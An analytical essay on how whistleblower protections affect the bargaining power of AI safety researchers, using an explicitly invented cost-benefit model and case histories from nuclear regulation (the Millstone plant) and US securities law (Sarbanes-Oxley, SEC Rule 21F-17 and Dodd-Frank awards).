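# Whistleblower laws and the bargaining position of AI safety staff

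## How legal protection can change the bargaining between a safety employee and a firm

Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish workers who report wrongdoing or danger. *Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of the law and economics of the subject, defines whistleblowing as the disclosure of "unlawful, immoral or illegitimate practices" by an organisation's current or former worker to a person or body that may be able to act on them. The US Congress passed such laws for nuclear power in the 1970s and for publicly traded companies in 2002, and the European Union adopted a general one in 2019. California's law for companies that build the most capable AI models, part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026.

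At an AI company, the people most likely to need a whistleblower law are the safety staff, who test models for dangerous behaviour, assess catastrophic risk or run the company's safeguards. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026), a paper on how auditors should handle tips, argues that employees and contractors will probably see many of the risks of advanced AI before any outside auditor or regulator does. But few rules oblige an AI company to take its safety staff's advice. Whether a ban on punishing them makes the company more likely to listen depends on how much leverage it gives them. Employees have leverage when refusing their request would leave the company worse off than granting it.

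Suppose a researcher who tests models before release gets some worrying results on a new model and asks for two more weeks of testing. Her managers, who have announced a launch date, may well break no law by refusing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the state's governor, gives almost the same example, noting that a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy may violate no existing statute.

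In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a member of an organisation that is going wrong can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). If the researcher resigns, the company has to replace her, which may hurt, but it is also rid of the person who was making trouble about the tests. If she stays and objects, her managers can hear her out and still launch on time. Voice has more force when ignoring it could have unpleasant consequences for the managers, such as a report to somebody outside the company.

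That step is dangerous for her because most employment in the United States is at will, meaning either side may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract or statute forbids the reason. Her managers could retaliate against a report with punishments such as dismissal, demotion, a pay cut or harassment. Bigus and Momsen also list withheld promotions, harm to a person's reputation and blacklisting across an industry among the forms of retaliation the EU forbids. A whistleblower statute makes an exception to the at-will rule. The company may still dismiss the researcher for poor work, or for no reason, but not for a protected disclosure, which is a report whose content, channel and author all meet the statute's conditions. The channel is often a particular public body, called the receiving authority. If she writes to a newspaper instead, or reports a danger that the statute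 does not cover, she may lose this protection.

### The employee's decision

A small model makes it easier to see where protection enters the bargaining and how much it can do. Let V be what it is worth to the researcher, in money, that the receiving authority acts on her report, and let q be the chance that it acts. Let C be what retaliation would cost her and r the chance that it comes. The law restores a share s of that cost, through reinstatement, back pay or damages. She reports if

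qV > r(1 − s)C.

A dollar figure is a crude measure of conscience, but V only has to represent how much of her own money the employee would give up to have the authority intervene.

The numbers in this example are invented. Retaliation would cost the employee $2 million in salary, shares and later job offers, and she thinks it has a one in two chance of happening. The authority acts on one report in ten, and action would be worth $5 million to her. Her expected gain from reporting, the left side, is therefore $0.5 million. Without protection (s = 0), her expected loss, the right side, is $1 million, so she keeps quiet. If the law restores 60 per cent of her loss (s = 0.6), the right side falls to $0.4 million and she reports. She reports only if the law restores more than half of her loss (s > 0.5), so a statute that restored 40 per cent would not change her decision.

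How realistic is a one-half chance of retaliation? It depends on whom one counts. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) puts the share of its whistleblowers who suffered retaliation at 57 to 67 per cent, though cases that end up as case studies are probably among the worse ones. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, cite older research by Near and Miceli with rates from 6 to 38 per cent. This spread matters to the result. With the other invented numbers held fixed, raising s to 0.6 changes the researcher's decision only if r lies between 0.25 and 0.625. Below that band she would report without any law, and above it she would stay silent in spite of one. Both sets of figures straddle an edge of the band. (A statute may also lower r, since an employer that expects to pay damages has a reason to hold back. The example ignores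 this, and to that extent it understates what protection does.)

The share s is also hard to raise close to 1. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati, 2017) lists ostracism, damage to health and worse job prospects among the personal costs of whistleblowing, and a court can order back pay far more easily than it can repair any of these. Givati adds that the cost is likely to be higher for young employees of a start-up than for older ones about to retire from a car manufacturer, which suggests a large C for much of the AI industry. Claims can also fail. The US Department of Labor's Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles retaliation complaints under many federal statutes, dismissed 56 per cent of the 27,921 cases it determined between 2006 and 2016, according to Mechtenberg and colleagues. Some of those complaints were surely weak, but an employee has to decide whether to report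 before she knows how an official will judge her complaint.

### The firm's decision

The managers face a choice of their own. Let K be what it would cost the firm to concede, here the price of a two-week delay. If they refuse, the researcher reports with probability p. The firm loses L if the authority then acts, and it loses M from publicity or lawsuits whether the authority acts or not. The managers concede if

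p(qL + M) > K.

Legal protection affects the firm by raising p, the managers' estimate of the probability that their researcher will report. The managers do not know V, how much she cares, so they have to guess. Her inequality implies that she reports if V is above r(1 − s)C/q, which in the example is $10 million without protection and $4 million with it. Suppose the managers think that V is above $10 million for one safety employee in twenty and above $4 million for half of them. The law then raises p from 0.05 to 0.5.

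In the first case, the authority is weak. L is $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53 for a single violation, and M is $20 million. Without protection, the firm's expected cost of refusing is 0.05 × ($0.1 million + $20 million), or about $1 million. With protection, it is about $10 million. If the delay would cost $5 million, the managers now give the researcher her two weeks. If a rival is about to launch and the delay would cost $30 million, they still refuse.

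If the authority's action would instead cost the firm $1 billion, perhaps because the authority can block the release, the term in brackets grows from about $20 million to $120 million.

| | Weak authority (L = $1m) | Strong authority (L = $1bn) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection (p = 0.05) | Expected loss about $1m: wins neither concession | Expected loss $6m: wins the $5m concession, barely |
| Protection (p = 0.5) | Expected loss about $10m: wins the $5m concession | Expected loss $60m: wins the $5m and the $30m concession |

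Legal protection alone wins cheap concessions, but in this example the expensive one also requires a strong authority. Because p multiplies everything else, the same rise in p adds about $9 million of pressure on the firm when the authority is weak and $54 million when it is strong.

Nearly all the pressure on the firm in the weak-authority case comes from M. Without M, a protected researcher threatens the firm with an expected loss of $50,000, which will not delay any launch. A confidential report to a public body may never reach the press, and statutes tend to set stricter conditions for protecting employees who go to the press than for those who go to officials. Under the EU's 2019 directive, as Bigus and Momsen describe it, an employee may go straight to the authorities but is protected in going to the media only in narrower circumstances, such as when there is an imminent or manifest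 danger to the public interest or when the authorities prove ineffective. So if the authority is weak and the report stays secret, the researcher has very little to bargain with, however well the law protects her job.

The firm's inequality also assumes that the researcher will stay silent if she gets a concession. If she would report anyway, the managers gain nothing by giving her the two weeks. The published work closest to this mechanism is Iwasaki's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018). It argues that many employees first raise a concern inside the company and go to an enforcement agency only if nobody deals with it, and that the threat of this second step deters corporate crime. Cash rewards for whistleblowers can strengthen the threat, but excessive rewards tempt employees to skip the internal report, which leaves managers no chance to concede. Bigus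 and Momsen expect a similar effect from the EU directive, without cash rewards. They reason that employers will want internal channels that work because employees may otherwise report outside the company, which could do more damage than an internal report. In the model, a working internal channel is a concession with a small K.

### Economists' models, and what this one leaves out

Economists have mostly modelled whistleblowers who help an enforcer catch a firm that has broken the law, and have compared policies by which deters the offence best or at the lowest cost. The researcher in the example may instead be objecting to a lawful decision, and she wants it changed before anyone is harmed. The economists' results still test the two inequalities, in which a larger q or L always helps her.

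Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, ask how readily a regulator should follow up tips and how hard it should punish the firms it catches. The answer depends on why people report. Mechtenberg and colleagues list the motives in Heyes and Kapur's model as a wish to clear one's conscience, concern for social welfare, and disgruntlement. In general, the best policy involves neither maximal penalties nor routine pursuit of complaints, even when pursuit costs the regulator nothing. The single number V does not distinguish between motives. A researcher who wants an AI model tested has less reason to report once her managers have agreed to test it, but one with a grudge may report anyway, so managers who suspect a grudge have less reason to concede.

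Givati's two papers are closer in structure to this model. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) includes the personal cost that whistleblowers bear and the risk that a reward encourages false reports. The 2017 article adds the chance that a true report fails, which is 1 − q here. In that article, a less severe violation may call for a larger reward than a grave one, because the law often attaches a small sanction to a lesser violation, and a small sanction deters the offender only if he thinks a report is quite likely. Similarly, in the firm's inequality, the smaller L and M are, the larger p must be before the managers give way. A reward would raise p by adding to the left side of the employee's inequality, while job protection only subtracts from the right.

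A harder objection comes from *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019). In its model, an authority wants to use an insider's messages to decide when to intervene, but the wrongdoer can threaten to punish the insider if it does. If the authority intervenes only after receiving a message, the wrongdoer can infer from any intervention that the insider talked, and can punish the insider for it. An authority that responds too readily to messages therefore stops receiving them. The two inequalities treat q and r as separate numbers, but on this argument raising q can also raise r.

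Safety staff are especially easy to identify as whistleblowers because only a handful of people may know a given test result. If a researcher argues with her managers about a test and auditors examine that test a week later, the managers have reason to suspect her even if her name was not on the report. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* proposes that auditors stop choosing targets as a fixed function of the reports they receive, so that a developer cannot infer from an audit's timing or target that a particular employee filed a report. The drawback is that some audits would have no report behind them, and some reports would not lead to an immediate audit.

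The model leaves out false reports, but Mechtenberg and colleagues studied them in an experiment. Students in Hamburg played employers, employees, prosecutors and third parties. An employer could gain 50 points by misbehaving, at the third party's expense, but was fined 60 if the prosecutor investigated. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had filed a report, and lost points by investigating an innocent employer. In one version the employer could dismiss any employee, while in the other it could not dismiss one who had filed a report.

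Protection raised reporting. Among productive employees, whom employers mostly wanted to keep, the share willing to report misbehaviour rose from 64 to 89 per cent. Among unproductive employees, who could otherwise expect to lose their jobs, the share willing to report an employer who had done nothing wrong rose from 23 to 81 per cent. Prosecutors responded to the increase by investigating a smaller share of reports, 65 per cent with protection compared with 93 per cent without it. The improvements in detection and deterrence that the theory had predicted did not appear. In further versions of the experiment, false reports explained only part of the prosecutors' reluctance to investigate.

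If an authority's willingness to act fell in the same proportion in the worked example, q would drop from 0.1 to about 0.07. The researcher's expected gain from acting would then be $0.35 million, less than the $0.4 million that retaliation still costs her under the law, so she would be silent again. The experiment's participants were students playing for about 21 euros each, so it is weak evidence of how a public agency would behave. An expert could also check test results on an AI model, whereas the reports in the experiment came with nothing to check. Still, the experiment shows how protection could undo part of its own effect, by leading the authority to stop believing the reports it receives.

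The model also assumes that the researcher decides alone. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2019) study several potential victims of one abuser. When the punishment is large relative to what the abuser gains, each victim is more willing to report if the others are too. But the abuser also avoids wronging many people at once, so a real victim has reason to think the others have nothing to report. Together, these effects can make reports lose almost all their value as evidence, and abuse remains common. One remedy they derive is a smaller punishment, the opposite of what the firm's inequality suggests. This result may not apply to safety staff. Colleagues who have all read the same test results share their information, and if one speaks, the others can confirm it. Their willingness to report when others do could make p rise quickly.

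The last omissions concern what the firm does before a dispute begins. De Mot and Mungan (2024) point out in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* that where the law pays whistleblowers, employers may choose staff partly by how unlikely they are to blow the whistle, which lowers productivity. Job protection could have a similar effect, because an AI company that fears reports can hire people who seem unlikely to make them.

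A firm can also respond to whistleblower protection by telling its safety staff less. Banerjee, Hu and Kim (2024), in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication*, model a manager who can divert company money and who privately tells an employee how a project is going. She uses this information in her work and can leak it to investors. Stronger incentives to leak reduce the diversion of money, but they also make investors attend more closely to leaks. The manager then has more to gain from overstating the project's prospects to the employee, which leaves her working from bad information. If the firm depends enough on well-informed staff, this harm can outweigh the benefit and lower the firm's value. Banerjee and colleagues describe a related model by Nan and Zheng (2023), in which a manager hides a product defect from the employee who could have fixed it because she would be too likely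 to blow the whistle.

Safety work at an AI company depends heavily on this kind of trust, since the researcher can test only the models and settings that colleagues show her. If her managers respond to a whistleblower law by leaving her out of meetings and restricting who sees the results, p and the quality of the testing both fall. A rule against punishing people for reports is poorly suited to stopping this, because nobody has reported anything yet.

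## Nuclear power: protected reports backed by a regulator that can shut plants (1974 to today)

American nuclear plant operators have less freedom to withhold information from their safety staff. Federal regulations require operators and their contractors to run inspection programmes, and to give inspectors enough authority and independence to find problems and check that they have been fixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which wrote these regulations, also licenses the plants and can keep a reactor shut. The industry is therefore a good place to look for the strong-authority case in the bargaining model.

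Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) through the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It added a section protecting employees in 1978, then rewrote that section in 1992 and renumbered it from 210 to 211. Section 211 lets a worker who has suffered retaliation seek her job back and lost pay through the Department of Labor. A separate NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, lets the NRC punish the plant for the retaliation.

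### How a claim works

If a plant dismisses an engineer who told her manager that a pump did not meet NRC rules, she has 180 days to complain to the Secretary of Labor under the 2005 version of the Energy Reorganization Act. She must first produce some evidence that her report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it played some part in the dismissal. The department must drop the case at this stage if she cannot do so, or if the company shows by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway.

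Otherwise the department investigates, and the parties can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, who applies the same two tests. The Act allows 30 days for the investigation and 90 for an order. If the employee wins, the company must reinstate her with back pay and, at her request, cover her legal costs. The Secretary may also order it to pay damages. If the Secretary has not decided within a year, she can start again in federal court.

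Congress wrote most of these terms in 1992. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), a marked-up copy of the section with staff comments, shows the earlier terms. A worker had only 30 days to file and had to prove that her report was a "motivating factor", a harder test than the current one. The employer could then still win by showing that it would more probably than not have done the same without the report. Relief was also slow. Carolyn Larry, a Detroit Edison employee, waited nearly five years between a judge's decision in 1986 and the Secretary's order of relief. Since 1992 the Secretary has had to order reinstatement and back pay as soon as a judge recommends them, before the final decision. In the model, all these changes raise s, the share of her loss that an employee can expect the law to restore.

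She still has to show that her report was a protected disclosure. According to the Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, a summary of rulings, she need not cite a rule or prove a violation, only reasonably believe that the plant may not be meeting nuclear safety standards. But courts have required the report to concern safety "definitively and specifically". In *Sanders v. Energy Northwest* (2014), a federal court rejected the claim of an employee who had argued with a supervisor about which department should fix one lapse in access control and how severely to rate another. Nobody disputed that the plant should deal with the lapses, and the court treated the argument as a disagreement about priority and depth. An AI researcher who wants two more weeks of testing might lose for the same reason, because her managers could say that they tested the model and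 disagreed with her only about when to stop.

### The NRC's own penalties

A claim under section 211 may cost a large utility very little. But under 10 CFR 50.7 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), the NRC can respond to retaliation by fining the plant's licence holder or a contractor, or by suspending, revoking or refusing a licence. According to the Department of Labor's digest, the NRC holds that it can do so even if the department has made no finding. This threat should lower r, the chance of retaliation, because a manager who dismisses an engineer puts the plant's licence at some risk.

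The rule can deter managers only if they know about it. In a 1984 information notice, the NRC suggested that some recent retaliation complaints had arisen because employers were unaware of the rule.

The two agencies also police agreements that keep workers quiet. In *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993), the Secretary of Labor refused to approve a settlement that limited a whistleblower's testimony. An NRC rule for firms that transport radioactive material, a counterpart of 50.7, bars any employment agreement or settlement that would discourage a worker from giving information to the NRC or to her employer. The NRC has similar rules for other licensed activities. The rule for companies that hold or seek approval of reactor designs, *Employee protection*, was still in force in July 2026.

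### Complaints inside the company

The 1978 section protected workers who started, testified in or assisted a proceeding under nuclear law, or "any other action to carry out the purposes" of that law. It did not mention complaints to an employer. Safety staff mostly complain to their own managers, so their protection depended largely on whether courts read "any other action" to include those complaints.

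Robert Mackowiak inspected welding at a plant under construction in Richland, Washington. In September 1981 he and his wife, also an inspector, met NRC investigators at their home. A manager at his employer, University Nuclear Systems, later asked an NRC inspector whether Mackowiak was involved in the allegations, and the inspector confirmed that he was. On the day the NRC discussed the allegations with the company, the company gave Mackowiak a written warning about his negative attitude. It laid him off the following January, although it considered him an excellent inspector.

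In *Mackowiak v. University Nuclear Systems, Inc.* (1984), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with the Secretary of Labor that the section protected inspectors who complained internally. The court reasoned that the NRC relied on inspectors to enforce its rules from inside the company, and that they could not do this if their employers were free to dismiss them for it. The company protested that it would have to keep "abrasive, insolent, and arrogant" inspectors. The court replied that employers could not dismiss inspectors for doing "their jobs too well". The ruling did not give Mackowiak his job back. The court told the Secretary to decide how much of his "bad attitude" was just persistence about safety, and whether the company would have dismissed him for the rest.

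Six months later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took the opposite view in *Brown & Root, Inc. v. Donovan* (1984). Charles Atchison, an inspector at the Comanche Peak plant, had filed reports on defective welds outside his assigned area and on other inspectors' qualifications. A superior wrote that he "refuses to limit his scope of responsibility", and the company dismissed him. The court held that the section protected only employees who had been in contact with a government body. It read "any other action", which followed a list of formal proceedings, to mean something similar to a proceeding. The judges also worried that the Secretary's reading might make any engineer who disagreed with a design hard to dismiss, because nearly every decision at a nuclear company bears on safety. They noted that company officers already faced penalties if they failed to pass on a safety violation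 to the NRC.

The Fifth Circuit had a reasonable textual argument, but its rule gave cautious inspectors a reason to bypass their managers and go straight to the NRC. The Tenth Circuit sided with the Ninth in *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock* (1985), calling internal inspection programmes the "eyes and ears" of the NRC. Congress settled the dispute in 1992 by expressly protecting employees who notify their employer of an alleged violation of nuclear law. The Employment Law Group's *DOJ ARB Rejects "Duty Speech" Defense to ERA Nuclear Whistleblower Retaliation Claims* describes a later ruling in which the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board confirmed that the protection also covers people whose job is to report such concerns.

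### Millstone

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down. During refuelling, operators move spent fuel into a pool of water, and the longer they wait, the less heat the pool has to remove. The safety analysis for Unit 1 at the Millstone plant in Connecticut assumed that operators would wait 150 hours before moving part of the core and 250 hours before moving all of it. The NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999) lists ten refuelling outages between 1974 and 1991 in which operators began moving the whole core sooner than the analysis assumed. In seven of them, they waited less than 150 hours.

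George Galatis, a senior engineer at the plant's owner, Northeast Utilities, noticed the problem with the pool's cooling in 1992. *Time*'s *Nuclear Warriors* (1996) reports that he pressed for a meeting in January 1993 and asked the company to hire a consultant. The consultant agreed with him and later warned that the pool could boil if its main cooling failed. In May, Galatis wrote to the vice president for nuclear engineering, Eric DeBarba, and threatened to go to the NRC. DeBarba set up a task force, which *Time* interprets as an attempt to appease him. A second consultant agreed with Galatis, and so did a third, a retired NRC official, who advised the company in March 1994 to reward him. The company set up another task force and began moving the fuel in stages, but did not change the cooling system.

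Galatis told his managers that he would go to the NRC, and he did so in April 1994. He waited months for a response and then filed again, this time listing 16 problems. He told *Time* that the company had meanwhile lowered his performance rating, sent his personnel file to its lawyers and offered to move him out of the nuclear group. DeBarba said he knew of no harassment.

The company gave way in July 1995 and applied for a licence amendment. An NRC official had told it that internal paperwork would not resolve the problem and that it needed the amendment before it could move another full core. The application included, for the first time, the cooling improvements that Galatis had wanted for three years. By then he no longer trusted the company. In August, he and a citizens' group petitioned the NRC to reject the application and suspend the plant's licence for 60 days, and newspapers across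 New England began covering the story.

The company then assigned 100 engineers to review the plant, and they found more than 5,000 items that needed attention before it could run again. In January 1996 the NRC placed all three Millstone reactors on its watch list of troubled plants. The company estimated that staying shut through June would cost $75 million, but all three units stayed shut for about two years, so the final cost must have been much larger. Unit 3 restarted in July 1998, but the company decided on economic grounds to decommission Unit 1. The NRC also fined the company $2.1 million in December 1997 for related violations, about 3% of the early estimate for the shutdown.

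The NRC eventually concluded that the plant had broken its rules by moving fuel too early, but not by moving the whole core. Galatis was right that the plant had violated its requirements for years. The NRC also found that the pool had never exceeded its temperature limit, so DeBarba was right that it had not boiled.

The managers knew by early 1994 that a report was nearly certain (p close to 1), and the NRC had the power to keep the plant shut throughout, so L was also large. They could still refuse because the NRC seemed unlikely to act. Its own project manager for Unit 1 had long known that Millstone moved the whole core, and he did not tell his superiors even after learning in June 1993 that this was a problem. An NRC report quoted a company official saying he could "blow it by" the regulators. If the managers put the cost of a shutdown at $75 million and the chance that the NRC would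 act at one in fifty, refusing Galatis had an expected cost of $1.5 million. At even odds, the expected cost was $37.5 million. By July 1995 an NRC official was telling them in person that he would oppose them, and they conceded.

The publicity came after this concession, but it probably helped cause the long shutdown. In the model, M, the cost of publicity, is separate from q, the chance that the authority acts. At Millstone, embarrassment gave the regulator an extra reason to be strict, so M may have raised q.

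Galatis still worked for Northeast in March 1996, but he believed his nuclear career was over and told *Time* he would not do it again.

### The safety-conscious work environment

In May 1996 the NRC published a policy statement, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns Without Fear of Retaliation*. It describes a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC, and managers review each concern promptly, prioritize it by its importance to safety and tell the employee what they have done. The statement sets out what the NRC expects but is not binding. At Millstone, however, the NRC made meeting this expectation a condition of restarting the plant.

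The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1996) cites the company's own reviews since 1991, which had repeatedly found that managers tended to punish employees for raising safety concerns. Before any unit could restart, the company had to adopt a plan for handling concerns and preventing retaliation. It also had to hire an NRC-approved outside overseer with free access to the site. The overseer would audit investigations, survey employees and report to the NRC and the company at the same time, at least quarterly. If an employee did not want to take a concern to the company or the NRC, the overseer had to pass it to the NRC and limit who learned the employee's name.

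The company hired Little Harbor Consultants. The contract barred the firm from other work for Northeast for a year after the oversight ended, so that it would not write flattering reports to win more business. Travers, the NRC's senior staff official, reported in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999) that Millstone had enlarged the staff who investigated concerns and now protected the identities of those who raised them. Employees rated the programme highly in surveys. However, an episode of possible retaliation had occurred in the summer of 1997, when the overseer was already on site. Travers recommended ending the oversight.

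### Did protection work?

The Millstone figures show that many employees were willing to report despite the risk. An NRC review group that examined ten years of concerns at the plant counted an average of 42 allegations a year. *Time* cites an NRC study in which Northeast's rate of safety and harassment allegations was three times the industry average. Yet an internal company document from 1996 reported that 38 per cent of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly. People who distrust their managers may go to the regulator instead, which would explain both findings.

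The same ambiguity makes allegation counts a poor measure of success. The review group took the high count as a sign that the company's internal channels had failed. In 1999 Travers cited a substantial fall in allegations over four or five months as evidence that the channels now worked. A fall could also mean that employees had become more afraid to report, though the survey results at Millstone make Travers's explanation more likely.

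There is less evidence that the law protected individuals. In the years before 1996, about two dozen Millstone employees claimed that the company had dismissed or demoted them for raising safety concerns, and the NRC fined the company in two of those cases. Some of the other claims may have been unfounded, and others may have led to settlements, so these figures do not show how often the law failed. They suggest, however, that a manager considering retaliation had little reason to expect a fine. Millstone was also an unusually bad plant, and its record is weak evidence about plants where managers listened, because concerns resolved at once would leave few traces in the NRC's files.

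### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI company could set up an employee concerns programme like Millstone's, but Northeast set up its programme under an order that kept the reactors shut until the programme was in place. American AI developers need no licence to train or release a model, and no regulator has the NRC's standing power to keep their products off the market. This mainly reduces L. An AI company that ignores its safety staff may face a fine, but the fine at Millstone was small compared with the cost of not running the reactors.

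The NRC also posts resident inspectors at plants. They already know how the plant works when they check a report, which should raise q. Because they are on site anyway, an inspection doesn't necessarily reveal that somebody talked, which should lower r. An inspector who confirms an employee's name to a manager, as in Mackowiak's case, removes that advantage. AI developers have no such government inspectors, so an authority that receives a report would have to ask the company for much of the evidence.

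Written technical standards affect both q and s. Once the NRC had the dates of the Millstone outages, it could compare them with the 250 hours in the safety analysis and find a violation. An AI researcher who thinks a model needs more testing usually has no such number to cite. An official would have to judge whether the testing was adequate, and might well decide not to act. A law like section 211 would also protect her less, because its clause on internal complaints covers alleged violations of nuclear law. If no rule sets how much testing is enough, she may have no violation to allege.

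The 250 hours came from the plant's own safety analysis rather than a government rulebook, but NRC rules forbade the company to depart from that analysis without a written evaluation. An AI company's published safety policy could serve the same purpose if its limits were as definite and the law held the company to them.

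## Finance: job protection, a ban on gag clauses and cash awards (2002 to today)

A publicly traded company that misstates its accounts breaks federal law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, can investigate and fine it. An accountant who finds false accounts therefore has a rule to cite and an authority that enforces it, while an AI safety researcher usually lacks both.

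Lawmakers and the SEC have given that accountant three kinds of help. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, protects her job. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011, bans agreements that stop her from talking to the SEC. If she reported, the company could use such an agreement to sue her or withhold money it owed her, even after she had left. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to the financial crisis, the SEC pays her a share of the fine.

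### Job protection under Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley bars public companies from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of SEC rules or any other federal law on fraud against shareholders. Employees may report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor. Congress therefore protected internal complaints from the start, which it had not clearly done for nuclear workers in 1978.

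A claim works much like a nuclear engineer's claim under section 211 and uses the same contributing-factor test. The employee complains to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which can order the company to reinstate her immediately, even if the company asks for a hearing. If the department has not finished within 180 days, she can take her claim to federal court.

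The legal director of the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, called the new law "the promised land". *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) examined every decision the Department of Labor made in the law's first three years, more than 700 in all. OSHA resolved 361 complaints and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6 per cent. Administrative law judges found for the employee in 6 of 93 appeals.

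Most of these employees lost before anyone decided whether their employer had retaliated. OSHA rejected two-thirds of cases, and the judges rejected 95 per cent, because the employee had missed a deadline or fell outside the law's terms. The deadline was then only 90 days, and a third of the employees who lost before a judge lost because they had missed it. Judges also rejected claims from employees of public companies' private subsidiaries, and from people who had reported fraud in general rather than fraud related to securities.

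Employees won 10.7 per cent of the cases in which OSHA considered whether the report had contributed to the punishment. They won 55.6 per cent of the cases in which judges considered the same question, but there were only a handful of these, and the employees who appealed may have had stronger claims. Moberly thinks OSHA misapplied a test that Congress had designed to favour employees, partly because the agency lacked money for investigations.

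Employees kept losing. By June 2010 the department had upheld 25 claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2010), an investigative newsroom. Employers' lawyers said the claims were weak. Some probably were, and good claims may settle before anyone rules on them, so the win rate understates an employee's prospects. But an employee who took OSHA's 3.6 per cent as her chance of winning would put s at no more than about 0.04, even if winning restored everything she had lost. The researcher in the worked example needed s to be above 0.5.

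The process was also slow. OSHA investigations took an average of 127 days in fiscal year 2005, although the regulations allowed 60. An employee who wants a launch delayed by two weeks will see it go ahead long before OSHA decides whether she keeps her job.

### Two repairs by the Supreme Court

Congress amended section 806 in the Dodd-Frank Act, lengthening the deadline to 180 days and extending protection to employees of subsidiaries. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that section 806 also protects employees of a public company's contractors. The plaintiffs, Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang, worked for private firms that advised or managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so a law that covered only a public company's own staff would have protected almost nobody in the mutual fund business.

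The majority mentioned possible limits, including that a "contractor" might have to be a firm that works for the public company for a significant time, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *SOX Protections for Employees of Public Companies' Contractors and Subcontractors* (2014). This could matter for the outside evaluators who test AI models before release. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) compares them to Lawson, because they see the evidence but work for somebody else. Some evaluators test models under an unpaid partnership with the developer, so a law that covers only contractors might not protect them.

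The other case concerned Trevor Murray, who wrote research for clients of the Swiss bank UBS. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make his reports more favourable to their business. The supervisor told him not to alienate them, and UBS fired him soon afterwards, in 2012, despite a recent strong performance review. A jury found for Murray in 2017, but a federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, threw out the verdict because the jury had not been required to find that UBS intended to retaliate.

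In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that an employee does not have to prove that her managers bore her ill will. This helps employees a great deal, since managers rarely write down such feelings.

After the ruling, the Second Circuit threw out Murray's verdict again in February 2025, this time because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. The court said "it is not enough merely to influence the termination"; the report must have helped to cause it (Claims Journal, 2025). Murray lost an award of $903,300 and $1.77 million for legal bills. He appealed, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, 13 years after UBS had fired him. The dispute matters outside finance because many whistleblower statutes use the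 same contributing-factor test.

A safety researcher whose managers want a milder report on a model is in a position similar to Murray's. Murray, however, could point to a federal rule that required his reports to be independent.

### The ban on agreements that impede reports

Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the company punished anyone or that any employee kept quiet as a result.

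KBR, an engineering contractor, paid $130,000 in the first case under the rule, in 2015. It had asked witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement warning that they could be disciplined or fired if they discussed the interview without the legal department's approval. The SEC knew of no employee whom the statement had silenced.

The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in September 2023 because it had new employees sign confidentiality agreements with no exception for communicating with the SEC. To collect deferred pay, departing employees also had to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. That month Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up any whistleblower award.

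Monolith's case is the most relevant to AI. Section 806 covers public companies and firms connected to them, but Rule 21F-17 applies to any person or company. Whistleblowers at OpenAI could therefore complain to the SEC about its agreements in 2024, even though the company was privately held. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the rule into federal AI law.

Apart from D. E. Shaw's, these penalties are small for the companies concerned. But a company can comply with the rule easily, by adding a sentence to its contracts and telling former employees that it will not enforce the old ones. In the model, K is close to zero, so even a modest expected fine should be enough to win the concession. The change then makes every later report a little less risky, which raises p.

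The rule covers communication with the SEC about securities law. It does not free an employee to tell a newspaper that a model is dangerous, and nearly all of the pressure in the worked example's weak-authority case came from publicity.

### Cash awards

Under Dodd-Frank, a person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information can earn an award if the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The award is 10 to 30 per cent of what the SEC collects and comes from a fund financed by violators' sanctions. If the violator cannot pay, the whistleblower may get nothing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who identified witnesses, explained complicated transactions and saved the staff much time, but received no payment because the SEC had collected no money.

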